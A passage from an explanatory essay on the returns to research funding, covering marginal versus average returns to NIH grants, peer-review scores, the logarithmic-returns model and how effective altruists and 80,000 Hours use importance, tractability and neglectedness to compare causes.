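At the bottom of the range, the $2 counts only drug sales, whereas the $5.50 counts everything that research adds to GDP. Clancy calls the drug figure an underestimate for this reason. The $5.50 is also a return on research and private investment together, while the $2 is a return on research alone. Compared with the average return of $12.80 per dollar of research alone, $2 would be only 16% of the average, rather than 36%. Neither percentage is a good measure of how much worse the marginal NIH project is than the typical one, because most of the difference could come from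 what each calculation includes.

Clancy's comparison is also between the marginal return to government research and the average return to all research. These would differ even if every government project were equally good, because about a third of government R&D is basic research, compared with 7% of private R&D, and basic research tends to have larger spillovers. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that if all R&D returns 67% a year and private R&D 55%, government R&D must return about 81%. Raising the $5.50 in the same proportion gives an average of $6.65 for government research, and $2 would be 30% of that.

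The ratios from within the NIH avoid these problems, but they are based on papers and patents rather than dollar returns. They are 57% to 93% for the stimulus research and 44% to 72% for patents after windfalls. Together they make it likely that a marginal NIH dollar achieves at least half as much as an average one. There is less evidence for other agencies.

These estimates apply to modest changes in spending. When Fieldhouse and Mertens use their estimate to predict the effects of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 US law that authorised more research on semiconductors and other fields, public R&D capital rises by just under 2%. Clancy says that there is no good evidence on how returns change over very large swings in funding, and doubts that the government could increase R&D tenfold and still earn a good return. A marginal return of 70% of the average applies at the present budget, and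 would be a poor basis for predicting the effects of tripling it, because the marginal return may change as spending grows.

### How well reviewers can rank proposals

As the lottery in the wheat example showed, the gap between the marginal and average returns depends largely on how well reviewers can rank proposals. To see roughly how large this effect is, suppose the benefits of proposals follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few are worth far more than the rest. A proposal one standard deviation above the median on a log scale is worth 2.7 times the median one, and the funder can pay for the top fifth. The ratio of the marginal to the average return then depends on the correlation between reviewers' scores and the logarithm of the benefits.

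| Correlation | Return at the cutoff ÷ average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 50% |

A low ratio is therefore partly a sign of good management. With perfect ranking, the project at the cutoff returns half the average, but it is still about 40% better than a project drawn by lottery. The stimulus comparison is weak evidence about reviewers, because in the model ratios of 57% to 93% would fit any correlation from about 0.13 to 0.84.

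Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, provide the main evidence that peer-review scores are informative. They followed more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer later patents that built on the work. The pattern held after they controlled for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants and institution, so reviewers were not just rewarding well-known applicants.

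Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because the NIH now funds few applications outside that group. Among these grants, scores poorly predicted which would be productive.

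The two findings are compatible, because a weak tendency can be clear across 130,000 grants and still be almost useless for choosing between two of them. That weakness matters to an applicant who has just missed the cutoff, because the decision was close to arbitrary. For the return on a larger budget, the overall tendency matters more, because errors about individual projects largely cancel out when a funder supports hundreds of them.

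Li and Agha's figures give a rough ratio of marginal to average output. If the scores of funded grants are spread evenly between the best and the cutoff, the cutoff lies about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. A grant at the cutoff would then produce about 12% fewer publications, 25% fewer citations and 31% fewer high-impact publications than the average grant. Its output would therefore be 69% to 88% of the average, well inside the range from the stimulus research. The calculation is crude, because the cutoff moved from year to year and the relation between scores and output may not be smooth.

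Both studies of scores follow only grants that the NIH funded, so they have no outcomes for the proposals it turned down, which are the ones a larger budget would pay for. If quality falls sharply somewhere below the present cutoff, neither study would detect it.

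## What does the logarithmic-returns model say, and how is it used to compare causes?

A donor has to assume how benefit grows with spending to estimate what a field would achieve with ten times the money, or to compare fields that no economist has studied. Effective altruists usually assume that it grows logarithmically, which means that every doubling of a field's total resources adds the same benefit.

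### The formula

Write B for a field's total benefit and R for its resources so far. The model is

B = k ln(R/R₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, R₀ is the spending level at which benefit starts, and k is a constant that scales the gains. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, calls this the law of logarithmic returns. He uses "law" as in Moore's law, to mean a good first approximation, and expects it to hold "over a reasonable range" in fields with many disparate problems.

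The slope of the curve, k/R, is the marginal return. If two fields have the same k and one has spent ten times as much as the other, its next dollar does a tenth as much. Doubling R adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, from any starting point, so going from $1 million to $2 million brings as much benefit as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Dividing the marginal return by the average return, B/R, gives

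marginal return ÷ average return = 1/ln(R/R₀)

which is the elasticity of benefit with respect to total resources. It depends only on how many times larger than R₀ the total has become. Suppose that k is $100 million and R₀ is $1 million.

| Total spending | Total benefit | Average return | Marginal return | Marginal ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $69 million | $34.70 | $50.00 | 144% |
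| $2.7 million | $100 million | $36.80 | $36.80 | 100% |
| $10 million | $230 million | $23.00 | $10.00 | 43% |
| $100 million | $461 million | $4.61 | $1.00 | 22% |
| $1 billion | $691 million | $0.69 | $0.10 | 14% |

At $100 million, an evaluator would correctly report that the field had returned $4.61 per dollar, although the next dollar would only break even. At the low-spending end of the table, the marginal return exceeds the average until spending reaches *e* times R₀, or about $2.7 million. The average rises up to that point, as it did in the greenhouse version of the wheat programme.

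Nobody observes R₀, the point where the curve would cross zero if extended back to the field's beginnings. Suppose the evaluator knows the $4.61 average at $100 million but has to guess R₀. A guess of $100,000 implies a marginal return of $0.67, and a guess of $10 million implies $2.00. Because the model is logarithmic, guesses that differ by a factor of 100 give marginal returns that differ only by a factor of 3, but the first is below break-even and the second is above it.

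The evaluator can avoid the problem by using recent progress, which requires neither R₀ nor the average return. As total spending rose from $50 million to $100 million, the field gained $69 million of benefit. Dividing that gain by 0.69 gives a k of $100 million, and dividing k by the $100 million spent gives a marginal return of $1 per additional dollar. If returns are logarithmic, the gain from the last doubling is a much better guide to the next dollar's return than the field's whole history.

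The measured NIH ratios, mostly above one half, do not refute the model, because the NIH studies compared grants from the same few decades, whereas the model's average includes the earliest and cheapest discoveries. With that full average, a ratio of one half would require R to be only 7.4 times R₀, which is hard to believe of a field as old as medicine. If we average over only the latest doubling of spending, the model gives an average return of $1.39 for every $1 of marginal return, a ratio of 72%.

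The formula fails near zero, giving a negative benefit below R₀ that falls to minus infinity as spending approaches zero. One repair is to use k ln(1 + R/R₀), which starts at zero and is almost identical once R is large. At 100 times R₀, the ratio of marginal to average return is about 22% with the original formula and 21% with the repaired one. At twice R₀, the ratio is 144% with the original but 61% with the repaired formula, under which the marginal return never exceeds the average. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a very young field appears to have rising or falling average returns. Both formulas also let the benefit grow without limit, although there is no further benefit to gain once a problem is solved.

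The main alternative to the logarithmic model is a power law, B = aR^ε, in which the elasticity is always ε, so the marginal return is the same fraction of the average return at every level of funding. If the wheat programme has an elasticity of 0.5 at its present $10 million, the next dollar returns $4 under either model.

| Total spending | Benefit, power law | Next dollar, power law | Benefit, logarithmic | Next dollar, logarithmic |
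|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $80 million | $4.00 | $80 million | $4.00 |
| $20 million | $113 million | $2.83 | $108 million | $2.00 |
| $100 million | $253 million | $1.26 | $172 million | $0.40 |

The two curves give total benefits within 5% of each other after a doubling, so a record that covers only one doubling will rarely show which curve is right. After a tenfold increase, one curve implies that the programme should keep growing, while the other implies that it is already too large.

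### Steady progress from growing budgets

Suppose a field's total resources grow exponentially, so that R = R₁e^(gt), where R₁ is the total at the start, *g* is the growth rate and *t* is time in years. Substituting this into the formula gives

B = k ln(R₁/R₀) + kgt

The first term is fixed and the second rises by k*g* every year, so exponentially growing inputs produce linear progress. If the growth rate halves, the rate of progress halves too, even though the field still spends more every year. If the budget stops growing, progress keeps slowing down. A field that spends $10 million every year doubles its total spending between years 10 and 20, but takes until year 40 to double it again and make the same gain.

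Cotton-Barratt uses the straight line to estimate the size of the gains. In his example, investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds about six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, or 0.6 months a year. Each 3% rise in total resources therefore adds 0.6 months. At that rate, total resources double in about 23 years, which adds about 14 months, so k is about 20 months. The example assumes that research produces the whole gain in healthy life expectancy and that total resources grow as fast as yearly investment. The second assumption is correct only if yearly investment has grown at 3% for a long time.

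A field can make the same progress every year for decades and still have diminishing returns. If its budget was growing exponentially, each year's progress cost more than the last. In the medical example, a dollar buys half as much healthy life as it did 23 years earlier.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To compare causes, effective altruists split the marginal return into three factors:

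- importance: the benefit from each per cent of the problem solved
- tractability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent rise in resources
- neglectedness: the per cent rise in resources that an extra dollar brings

When a funder multiplies them, the per cents cancel and leave benefit per dollar. In symbols, with S for the share of the problem solved,

dB/dR = (dB/dS) × (dS/(dR/R)) × (1/R)

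Suppose eradicating a livestock disease is worth $10 billion, researchers have spent $50 million on it, and doubling that spending would solve 10% of the problem. Each percentage point solved is worth $100 million. A 1% increase in spending costs $500,000 and solves 0.144 percentage points of the problem. The marginal return is $100 million × 0.144 ÷ $500,000, or about $29 per dollar.

The 0.144 is 10 divided by 69, because on a logarithmic curve the first per cent of a doubling of funding achieves more than the last. Dividing 10% by 100 instead gives 0.1 and a return of $20, which is about 30% too low, though this error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 10% figure.

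In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt calls this factorisation "mathematically trivial" but defends it because the three parts are easier to interpret and measure than their product. He describes the middle factor, tractability, as an elasticity, but it differs from the elasticity of benefit. Tractability is measured in percentage points of the whole problem, while the elasticity of benefit is based on the percentage rise in the benefit so far. If researchers have already solved 40% of the livestock disease problem, solving another 0.144 percentage points raises the benefit by 0.36%, and the elasticity is 0.36. As a field moves along a logarithmic curve, its tractability stays the same while its elasticity of benefit falls.

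The three-factor product holds for any curve, including one on which extra money does harm. The blogger finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, calls this version assumption-free and adds that, for the same reason, it cannot by itself show the prospects for future work. The logarithmic model also assumes that importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow. If each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, then dS/dR = T/R, where T is the constant tractability. Integrating gives S = T ln R plus a constant, and multiplying by the value of the whole problem gives the formula for B, with k equal to that value times T.

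The advice to prefer neglected problems depends on the added assumption that tractability is roughly independent of funding. Without it, a small R does not imply a high marginal return. A problem with a tenth of the funding has ten times the neglectedness, but if it is also a tenth as tractable, the next dollar does no more good there than on the better-funded problem.

### How 80,000 Hours scores problems

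80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers, has turned the three factors into a points system. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains the current version, in which the factors are called scale, solvability and neglectedness. Every two points represent a factor of ten. Adding points is therefore the same as multiplying the factors, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

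| Points | Scale: years of healthy life saved each year if solved | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 million | $100,000 or less | |
| 8 | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 0 | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

A problem gets the maximum scale score of 16 points if solving it would reduce the risk of human extinction by 10%. Other columns of the rubric convert world output and the incomes of the poor into the same points, and 80,000 Hours describes these conversions as extremely uncertain.

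A problem that scores 12 points for scale, 4 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability has the same total, 22, as one that scores 8, 8 and 6. The first is a hundred times larger but already receives a hundred times as much money, so an extra worker would do equal good on either. The second receives about $10 million a year, equivalent to about 100 full-time staff under the rubric. Doubling that staff would solve 10% of the problem and save 100,000 years of healthy life annually, or 1,000 for each new worker. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' own conversion table, which gives 10,000 years for a total of 24 and 100 for a total of 20, though 80,000 Hours recommends using the scores only to compare problems.

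It urges caution even about the comparisons. It says that a gap of four points, which represents a factor of 100, justifies "a reasonable level of confidence" that one problem is better to work on, while a gap of three or less looks like a close call. Some of its totals imply that one problem is 10,000 times better than another, but it does not endorse differences that large.

The points system suits a logarithmic curve because it defines solvability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and a logarithmic curve holds that share constant. Solvability was a qualitative score until a revision that 80,000 Hours (2017) announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. *How to make a difference*, 80,000 Hours' current career guide, calls a logarithmic relationship the most plausible and the most widely used. It concludes that if two problems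 are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. The guide makes an exception for issues with fewer than about 100 people working on them, where returns may still be increasing.

The framework defines solvability in one place as the share of the problem that a doubling of funding solves, and in another as the share of the *remaining* problem. The choice doesn't affect the estimated value of the next dollar, provided that scale refers to the same quantity as solvability, but it does change forecasts for larger increases in funding. If each doubling solves 10% of the original problem, ten doublings solve all of it. If each solves 10% of what is left, ten doublings solve about 65%, and no amount of money solves the whole problem.

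The rubric counts yearly spending, but the career guide notes that for a one-off solution such as a malaria vaccine, the relevant figure is total spending over the history of the research. The rubric also counts only direct effort. Most progress against ageing, for instance, probably comes from general biomedical research, which has a far larger budget than anti-ageing research. 80,000 Hours corrects for this by giving such problems a lower solvability score. A scorer who forgets the correction will treat ageing as much more neglected than it is.

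A related mistake is to measure importance and neglectedness for different problems. A 2025 post, *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations), warns against using a broad version of a problem for its importance and a narrow version for its funding. For example, counting all deaths from respiratory infections but only the money spent on a single vaccine would greatly inflate the product.

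Multiplying best guesses can mislead even when the definitions match. finm imagines a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it in an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1 and can almost certainly be solved in that time. The expected prize is about $500 and the expected chance of success is about half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. Similarly, a scorer who estimates scale and solvability separately will overrate an area of research that matters a great deal only if it turns out to be very hard.

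### Dividing a budget between causes

The logarithmic curve gives a simple rule for dividing money. As with the branches of a single budget, the best division makes the marginal returns equal, so

k₁/R₁ = k₂/R₂, and therefore R₁/R₂ = k₁/k₂

Each cause should receive resources in proportion to its k, which is the value of solving the problem multiplied by its tractability. Two equally tractable causes should therefore receive money in proportion to their importance. If one is ten times as important as the other and there is $110 million to divide, it should get $100 million and the other should get $10 million. The next dollar then does the same good in either cause.

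R₀ doesn't affect how the funder divides the budget among causes, but it can determine whether a small cause should receive anything. If the cause's share is less than about 2.7 times R₀, its average return is lower than what the same money would earn elsewhere, so the funder does better to leave it out.

The rule also depends on returns being logarithmic. The more slowly returns diminish, the larger the leading cause's share should be. On power-law curves with an elasticity of 0.5, a cause ten times as important should receive a hundred times the money. If returns do not diminish at all, the better cause should receive everything.

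The rule applies to everyone's combined resources, so it describes how the world should divide its money, not how a single donor should. Suppose the cause with ten times the k has received $50 million so far and the other has received $20 million. The next dollar does four times as much good in the first cause (10/50 against 1/20), and a donor with $10 million should give all of it there. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, which concerns a cause's share of the world's resources, from marginal priority, which concerns where the next dollar should go. In his example, climate change may deserve a very large share of the world's resources and still be a poor choice for the next dollar, because it already receives so much. He adds that a donor with an unusually good way of making progress on it could be an exception.

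### How much tractability can vary

The rule makes tractability as important as scale. In a dialogue that opens Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Amy thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. Bernard agrees, but suggests that A might be 100 times less tractable, in which case A should receive only three times as much as B. A 300-fold difference in scale is not unusual. For example, Kwa contrasts an estimate of 0.1% for the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century with the roughly 30% that many alignment researchers gave for advanced AI. Kwa argues that a 100-fold difference in tractability is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

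Kwa starts with a baseline problem that has a 10% chance of being solved with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling. On a logarithmic curve, that problem would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach even a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than this. He expects that with a thousand times the present effort, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost fully solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. Most problems worth considering therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

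By comparison, 80,000 Hours' rubric allows scale to vary by a factor of 100 million, neglectedness by a million and solvability by 10,000. If Kwa is right, a rough comparison of causes can rely mainly on scale and existing funding, which are easier to estimate. But a hundredfold range in tractability is still four points on the rubric, the gap 80,000 Hours requires before it feels reasonably confident in a ranking, so tractability can overturn many comparisons.

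Some of the narrowness also comes from which problems people choose to consider. A commenter on Kwa's post estimated how long a school student would need to solve various mathematical problems. The estimates ranged from about 10 hours for a long multiplication to more than 100,000 for a research question far ahead of its time, a factor of 10,000. Leaving out the very easy and very hard problems reduced the factor to 100. Another commenter suggested that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but not hopelessly vast. Few would call world hunger 90% solved, though fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. A programme that feeds a tenth of the undernourished solves at most 1% of the problem if the problem is feeding everyone, but 10% if it is feeding those who now go hungry. The importance of each per cent changes by the inverse factor, so the return per dollar is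 the same under either definition, but a tractability figure means little unless the problem's definition is given with it.

The lower limit of 1% per doubling is also disputable. In the same discussion, one commenter considered a student who has worked on a problem for 100 hours without success, and thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 was probably above 1%, since the student might find some trick. Another replied that a lower figure would be reasonable if the student had tried every method they knew and could not learn new ones. Past failure is evidence of difficulty, so the right figure for a field with a long record of failure may be below Kwa's range.

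Kwa lists several kinds of problem that fall outside his range. Some have returns that barely diminish. His example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each truckload costs about the same to remove. If clearing the pile costs $10,000, doubling a budget of $1,000 removes another 10% of it, and doubling a budget of $5,000 removes another 50%. Tractability then depends on the money already spent, and neglect is no advantage. For such problems Kwa replaces the three factors with two:

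marginal benefit = I × A

I is importance, and A, which he calls absolute tractability, is the percentage of the problem that each extra dollar solves. A equals tractability times neglectedness. In the rubbish pile example, it stays the same however much people have already spent. Returns that diminish non-logarithmically need the more general version, in which A can be any function of how crowded the field is. The logarithmic model is the special case where A is proportional to 1/R.

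Other problems may be impossible to solve, or researchers may have no way to start on them. Teleportation, for example, may be physically impossible. Even if it is possible, current theory provides no starting point, and the most useful step might be to study another part of physics in the hope of finding a new theory. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. For problems like these, the chance of success from one more doubling can be far below 1%, and the lack of other researchers is not a reason to work on them.

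The next doubling of funding can also be nearly worthless for a solvable problem. One commenter pointed out that when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, since neither sum could pay to distribute doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Early money can sometimes be valuable because it attracts later money, but in this case far more than $2 million was certain to follow whatever the first researchers did.

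Another commenter looked for ways to help people adapt to extreme heat and could not find any organisation working on it, so a donor had nowhere to send money. A funder could pay to set up new organisations, but with current spending close to zero, they could not use a logarithmic curve to predict how much progress those organisations would make, or how soon.

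## Why would returns to research be logarithmic?

Cotton-Barratt offers two arguments for the logarithmic curve, one for a single problem of unknown difficulty and one for a field with many problems. Both assume that difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, each equally likely.

### A single problem of unknown difficulty

The first argument comes from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where experts don't know even roughly how much work remains. He assumes that researchers solve such a problem completely once they have spent some amount D, and achieve nothing before that. A graph of benefit against spending would therefore have a single step at D. Since nobody knows D in advance, the expected benefit is an average over its possible values,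 which gives a smooth curve.

The shape of that curve depends on what people believe about D. Cotton-Barratt's test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, a belief like that has to be wide, and it is probably a smooth hump. He approximates the hump with a flat box that runs from x, the least that the solution could plausibly cost, to y, the most. Then

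chance of success by the time total spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose solving a problem could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely to contain the true cost, D. The range covers four orders of magnitude, so each has a 25% chance of containing D. Before any money is spent, we can therefore expect each doubling of total spending within the range to add about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The expected benefit is this chance multiplied by the value of a solution, so it rises logarithmically with spending.

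These figures change as researchers spend money without success. After $100 million, D must lie in the upper half of the box, and the next doubling of spending has a 15% chance of success. After $1 billion, the chance is 30%. It rises because the model assumes the problem will certainly be solved by the time spending reaches y, or $10 billion. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, the chance of success from the next dollar is α/z, where α is a constant, and the chance per doubling stays the same however much researchers have spent without success. He finds the box easier to use because people can guess an upper limit more readily than α.

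The problem may also be impossible. A reply below the essay recommends multiplying the value of the work by the current probability that a solution exists. If that probability is 50% at the start, the first doubling has a 3.8% chance of success. After $100 million has been spent without success, the probability that a solution exists has dropped to a third, and the next doubling has a 5% chance. After $1 billion, the probability that a solution exists is 20%, and the next doubling has a 6% chance. Growing doubt that the problem is solvable offsets most of the effect of the narrowing box, so the chance per doubling stays much closer to constant.

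The curve describes a forecaster's ignorance about a problem, not the problem itself. The spending record for a single problem couldn't confirm the curve, because it would show a flat line until the problem was solved and then a step. A forecaster who knows more should use a different curve. For example, success can be impossible at low levels of spending because a necessary routine step is expensive, as with the COVID-19 vaccine. If a slow but reliable method would cost $1 billion, the chance of success jumps at that amount, and the logarithm can describe only the search for a cheaper method.

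Wide uncertainty also limits what one contribution can achieve. finm warns against choosing an all-or-nothing problem on the grounds that, by a best guess, slightly more funding would solve it. Suppose the best guess for D is $1 billion, the rest of the world will spend $900 million, and a group of donors can add $200 million. If the best guess is right, the problem is solved only with the donors' money. Under the four-order box, their money raises the chance of success by 2.2 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt replied that the opposite mistake is also possible. If the best guess were $5 billion, the donors' money would seem useless, but under the same box it would still add 2.2 points.

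Total spending doesn't fully capture what researchers have learned from failure. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a solver who can't tell whether an approach has failed because it is flawed or because the whole problem is hard. The best policy is to work on one approach for a while, think of a second, give it the same amount of effort, and then divide effort between the two before trying a third. In one example, the solver starts the second approach after 1.06 units of time, returns to the first at 2.12 and starts the third at 2.25. The first approach deserves another try because the second's failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the first's failure weaker evidence that it is flawed.

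Spending $100 million on ten approaches gives more evidence about a problem's difficulty than spending $100 million on one. The single approach may be flawed, in which case the effort spent on it gives no evidence about the problem. The box model does not distinguish between these two ways of spending the money.

Wu does not derive a logarithm, and a simplified version of his set-up shows why uncertainty alone isn't enough to produce one. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, taking $10 million on average to solve, or hard, taking $1 billion, with a constant rate of success in each case. The first $1 million has about a 5% chance of solving it. After $100 million without success, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the next $1 million has a 0.1% chance. After $1 billion without success, the chance is still 0.1%, whereas on a logarithmic curve it would have fallen by another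 factor of ten. If there were many possible levels of difficulty, evenly spaced over orders of magnitude, the chance would keep falling roughly in proportion to 1/z.

### What an earlier solution is worth

If other people will probably solve a problem in the end, a grant's main effect is to bring the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, combined this idea with the box model to get a rule of thumb:

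benefit per dollar = (p × annual benefit) / (annual spending × ln(y/z))

Here z is everything spent so far, y is some larger total, and p is the probability of a solution by the time spending reaches y. His example is nuclear fusion. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* explains where the inputs come from:

- Annual spending is $5 billion. A quick search gave $1.5 billion, which he raised to allow for inputs other than money.
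- The annual benefit of a solution is $1,000 billion. This is a guess, equal to a bit over 1% of the world economy.
- There is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today, so p is 0.5 and ln(y/z) is 4.6.

0.5 × $1,000bn / ($5bn × 4.6) = about $22 per dollar

If researchers were certain to solve fusion this year, an extra dollar would bring the solution forward by one five-billionth of a year. With fusion worth $1,000 billion a year, that is worth $200. The remaining factor, 0.5/4.6 or 0.11, is the tractability. It accounts for the chance that the solution never comes, or comes when the annual budget is much larger and an extra dollar saves less time.

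The growth rate of spending does not appear in the rule because its two effects cancel. With exponential growth, the box model gives the same chance of success every year until spending reaches y. Faster growth raises that chance but reduces the time that a dollar spent today will save in later years. The rule also assumes that other funders don't react to the grant, that the solution arrives all at once, and that getting it a year earlier has the same present value whenever that happens. Cotton-Barratt thinks these simplifications mostly introduce errors of no more than a factor of two or three.

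If spending grows by 3% a year, the total takes about 156 years to reach 100 times its present level, so the rule assumes a 0.3% chance of success each year, beginning now. That starting date matters a good deal for fusion. If success is impossible for the next 20 years and the later chances stay the same, the return falls from $22 to about $12, because the budget is smallest in the early years. For this reason, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates* restricts the rule to problems that researchers could plausibly solve within a decade or two.

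The guess about y/z has a limited effect on the estimated return because the rule uses only the logarithm of y/z. Raising y/z from 100 to 1,000 lowers the return from $22 to $14. Using the unadjusted $1.5 billion figure for annual spending would raise the return to $72.

A second estimate, posted below the fusion example, assumes that anti-ageing research currently receives $1 billion a year, that success would add 250 million years of healthy life annually, and that the chance of success is 20% by the time spending has grown 300-fold. The rule then gives about $114 per year of healthy life. The same person's earlier estimate for this problem was a couple of orders of magnitude better, which shows how much the inputs can vary. A figure such as $22 is therefore enough reason to look more closely at fusion, but weak evidence that it should rank above a problem that scores $10.

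Cotton-Barratt also works out when a funder who pays for all the research should stop increasing it. Instead of spending a dollar now, the funder could invest it and spend it a year later. At 3% interest, extra research is worth funding until total spending equals the tractability times the annual benefit, divided by 0.03. For fusion, this total is about $3.6 trillion if the tractability stays at 0.11. Annual spending that had grown by 3% a year to reach $5 billion would add up to about $170 billion so far.

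None of this applies when a solution is useful only before a certain date. In his reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt gives this as the main case where it is wrong to think of a grant as a speed-up. The grant's value is then how much it raises the chance of success by that date, multiplied by the value of a solution.

### A field with many problems

According to the second argument, a field's history should show logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of separate problems and assumes that their difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that a problem's benefit is unrelated to its difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

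Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. The three groups cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion in total. If benefit is unrelated to difficulty, each group yields roughly the same benefit, so researchers who start with the easiest problems have to spend ten times as much on each group as on the one before for the same gain.

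Researchers may not work in that order, so Cotton-Barratt compares three:

- **Best first:** they know every problem's benefit and difficulty, and start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.
- **Easiest first:** they know the difficulties but not the benefits.
- **All in parallel:** they know neither, and divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems.

Best-first work also gives roughly logarithmic returns. If difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and benefits vary less, the ratios of benefit to difficulty also range over several orders of magnitude, and the same argument applies. Real researchers know something about their problems but not everything, so their results should fall between those of best-first and parallel work.

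To test parallel work, Cotton-Barratt takes 100 problems of equal benefit. The first has a difficulty of 1, and each later problem is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, up to 125 for the hardest. Solving all 100 takes about 2,610 units of effort. (He gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem.) When researchers working in parallel have solved n problems, they have spent the sum of those n difficulties, plus (100 − n) times the difficulty of the nth problem. The second term is there because each unsolved problem has received as much effort as the nth.

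| Effort spent | Solved, in parallel | Effort to solve one more | Solved, easiest first | Effort to solve one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8.7 | 49 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 33.9 | 80 | 49.6 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 47.1 | 94 | 98.1 |

If returns are logarithmic, the marginal return at 1,000 units is 0.2 times its value at 200. Under parallel work, it is 0.26 times that value. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, a logarithmic model predicts that the marginal return will halve, but under parallel work it falls only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems instead of 100, it falls by a factor of 1.9 over that range, very close to the prediction.

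Returns diminish too slowly in the parallel case because each solved problem frees effort for those that remain. After about 80 solutions, this effect outweighs the rising difficulty, and the marginal return begins to increase. The hardest problem needs only 6 more units after the second hardest is solved, because it has already received 119. Cotton-Barratt suspects this is an artefact of the model. He thinks that in most fields more work increases the number of open questions, though a closed list such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics might be an exception.

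Researchers solve fewer problems when they don't know which are easiest, even when this barely changes the shape of the curve. At 200 units, researchers who start with the easiest problems have solved three times as many as those who work in parallel.

### When the assumptions fail

In the table's easiest-first column, the number of problems solved after R units of effort is ln(1 + R/20)/ln 1.05, rounded down. This is the repaired logarithmic curve, k ln(1 + R/R₀), with R₀ equal to 20 units. Early doublings of effort solve fewer problems than later ones. Doubling from 10 to 20 units solves 6 more problems, doubling from 100 to 200 solves 13, and doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 solves 14. Someone who measured progress per doubling in the field's first years and projected it forward would underestimate later progress.

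When nearly all the field's problems have been solved, the logarithmic pattern overestimates progress instead. After 2,000 units, it suggests another 14 solutions from the next doubling, but only 6 problems are left. A funder can't tell from the earlier progress that the end is near, because the gain per doubling was steady until then. The same would be true if no present method could solve a field's remaining problems.

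Cotton-Barratt accepts that the easiest breakthroughs are sometimes the most valuable. Suppose that in the field with problems costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to solve, each problem is worth half as much as one in the group before. The benefits from the three groups are then in the ratio 4:2:1, and the total could never exceed twice the benefit of the first group, however many groups followed. Each tenfold rise in difficulty cuts the return on the next dollar by a factor of 20 instead of 10, so a funder who relied on the logarithmic model would put too much into a mature field.

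If each group of harder problems is instead worth twice as much as the one before, the groups yield returns of 1, 2 and 4, and the marginal return falls by a factor of only 5 for each tenfold rise in funding. Over a long range, total returns then follow a power law with an elasticity of about 0.3. A funder who assumed logarithmic returns would stop funding too early.

Returns can also be logarithmic when the assumptions about benefits and difficulties both fail, if the departures offset each other. A field might have twice as many problems in each harder group, each worth half as much. Every group would then bring the same total benefit, and returns would still be logarithmic, although each group would cost 20 times as much as the one before instead of ten. An even spread of difficulties is just one way to meet the general condition, which is that multiplying total cost by a given factor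 always adds roughly the same benefit.

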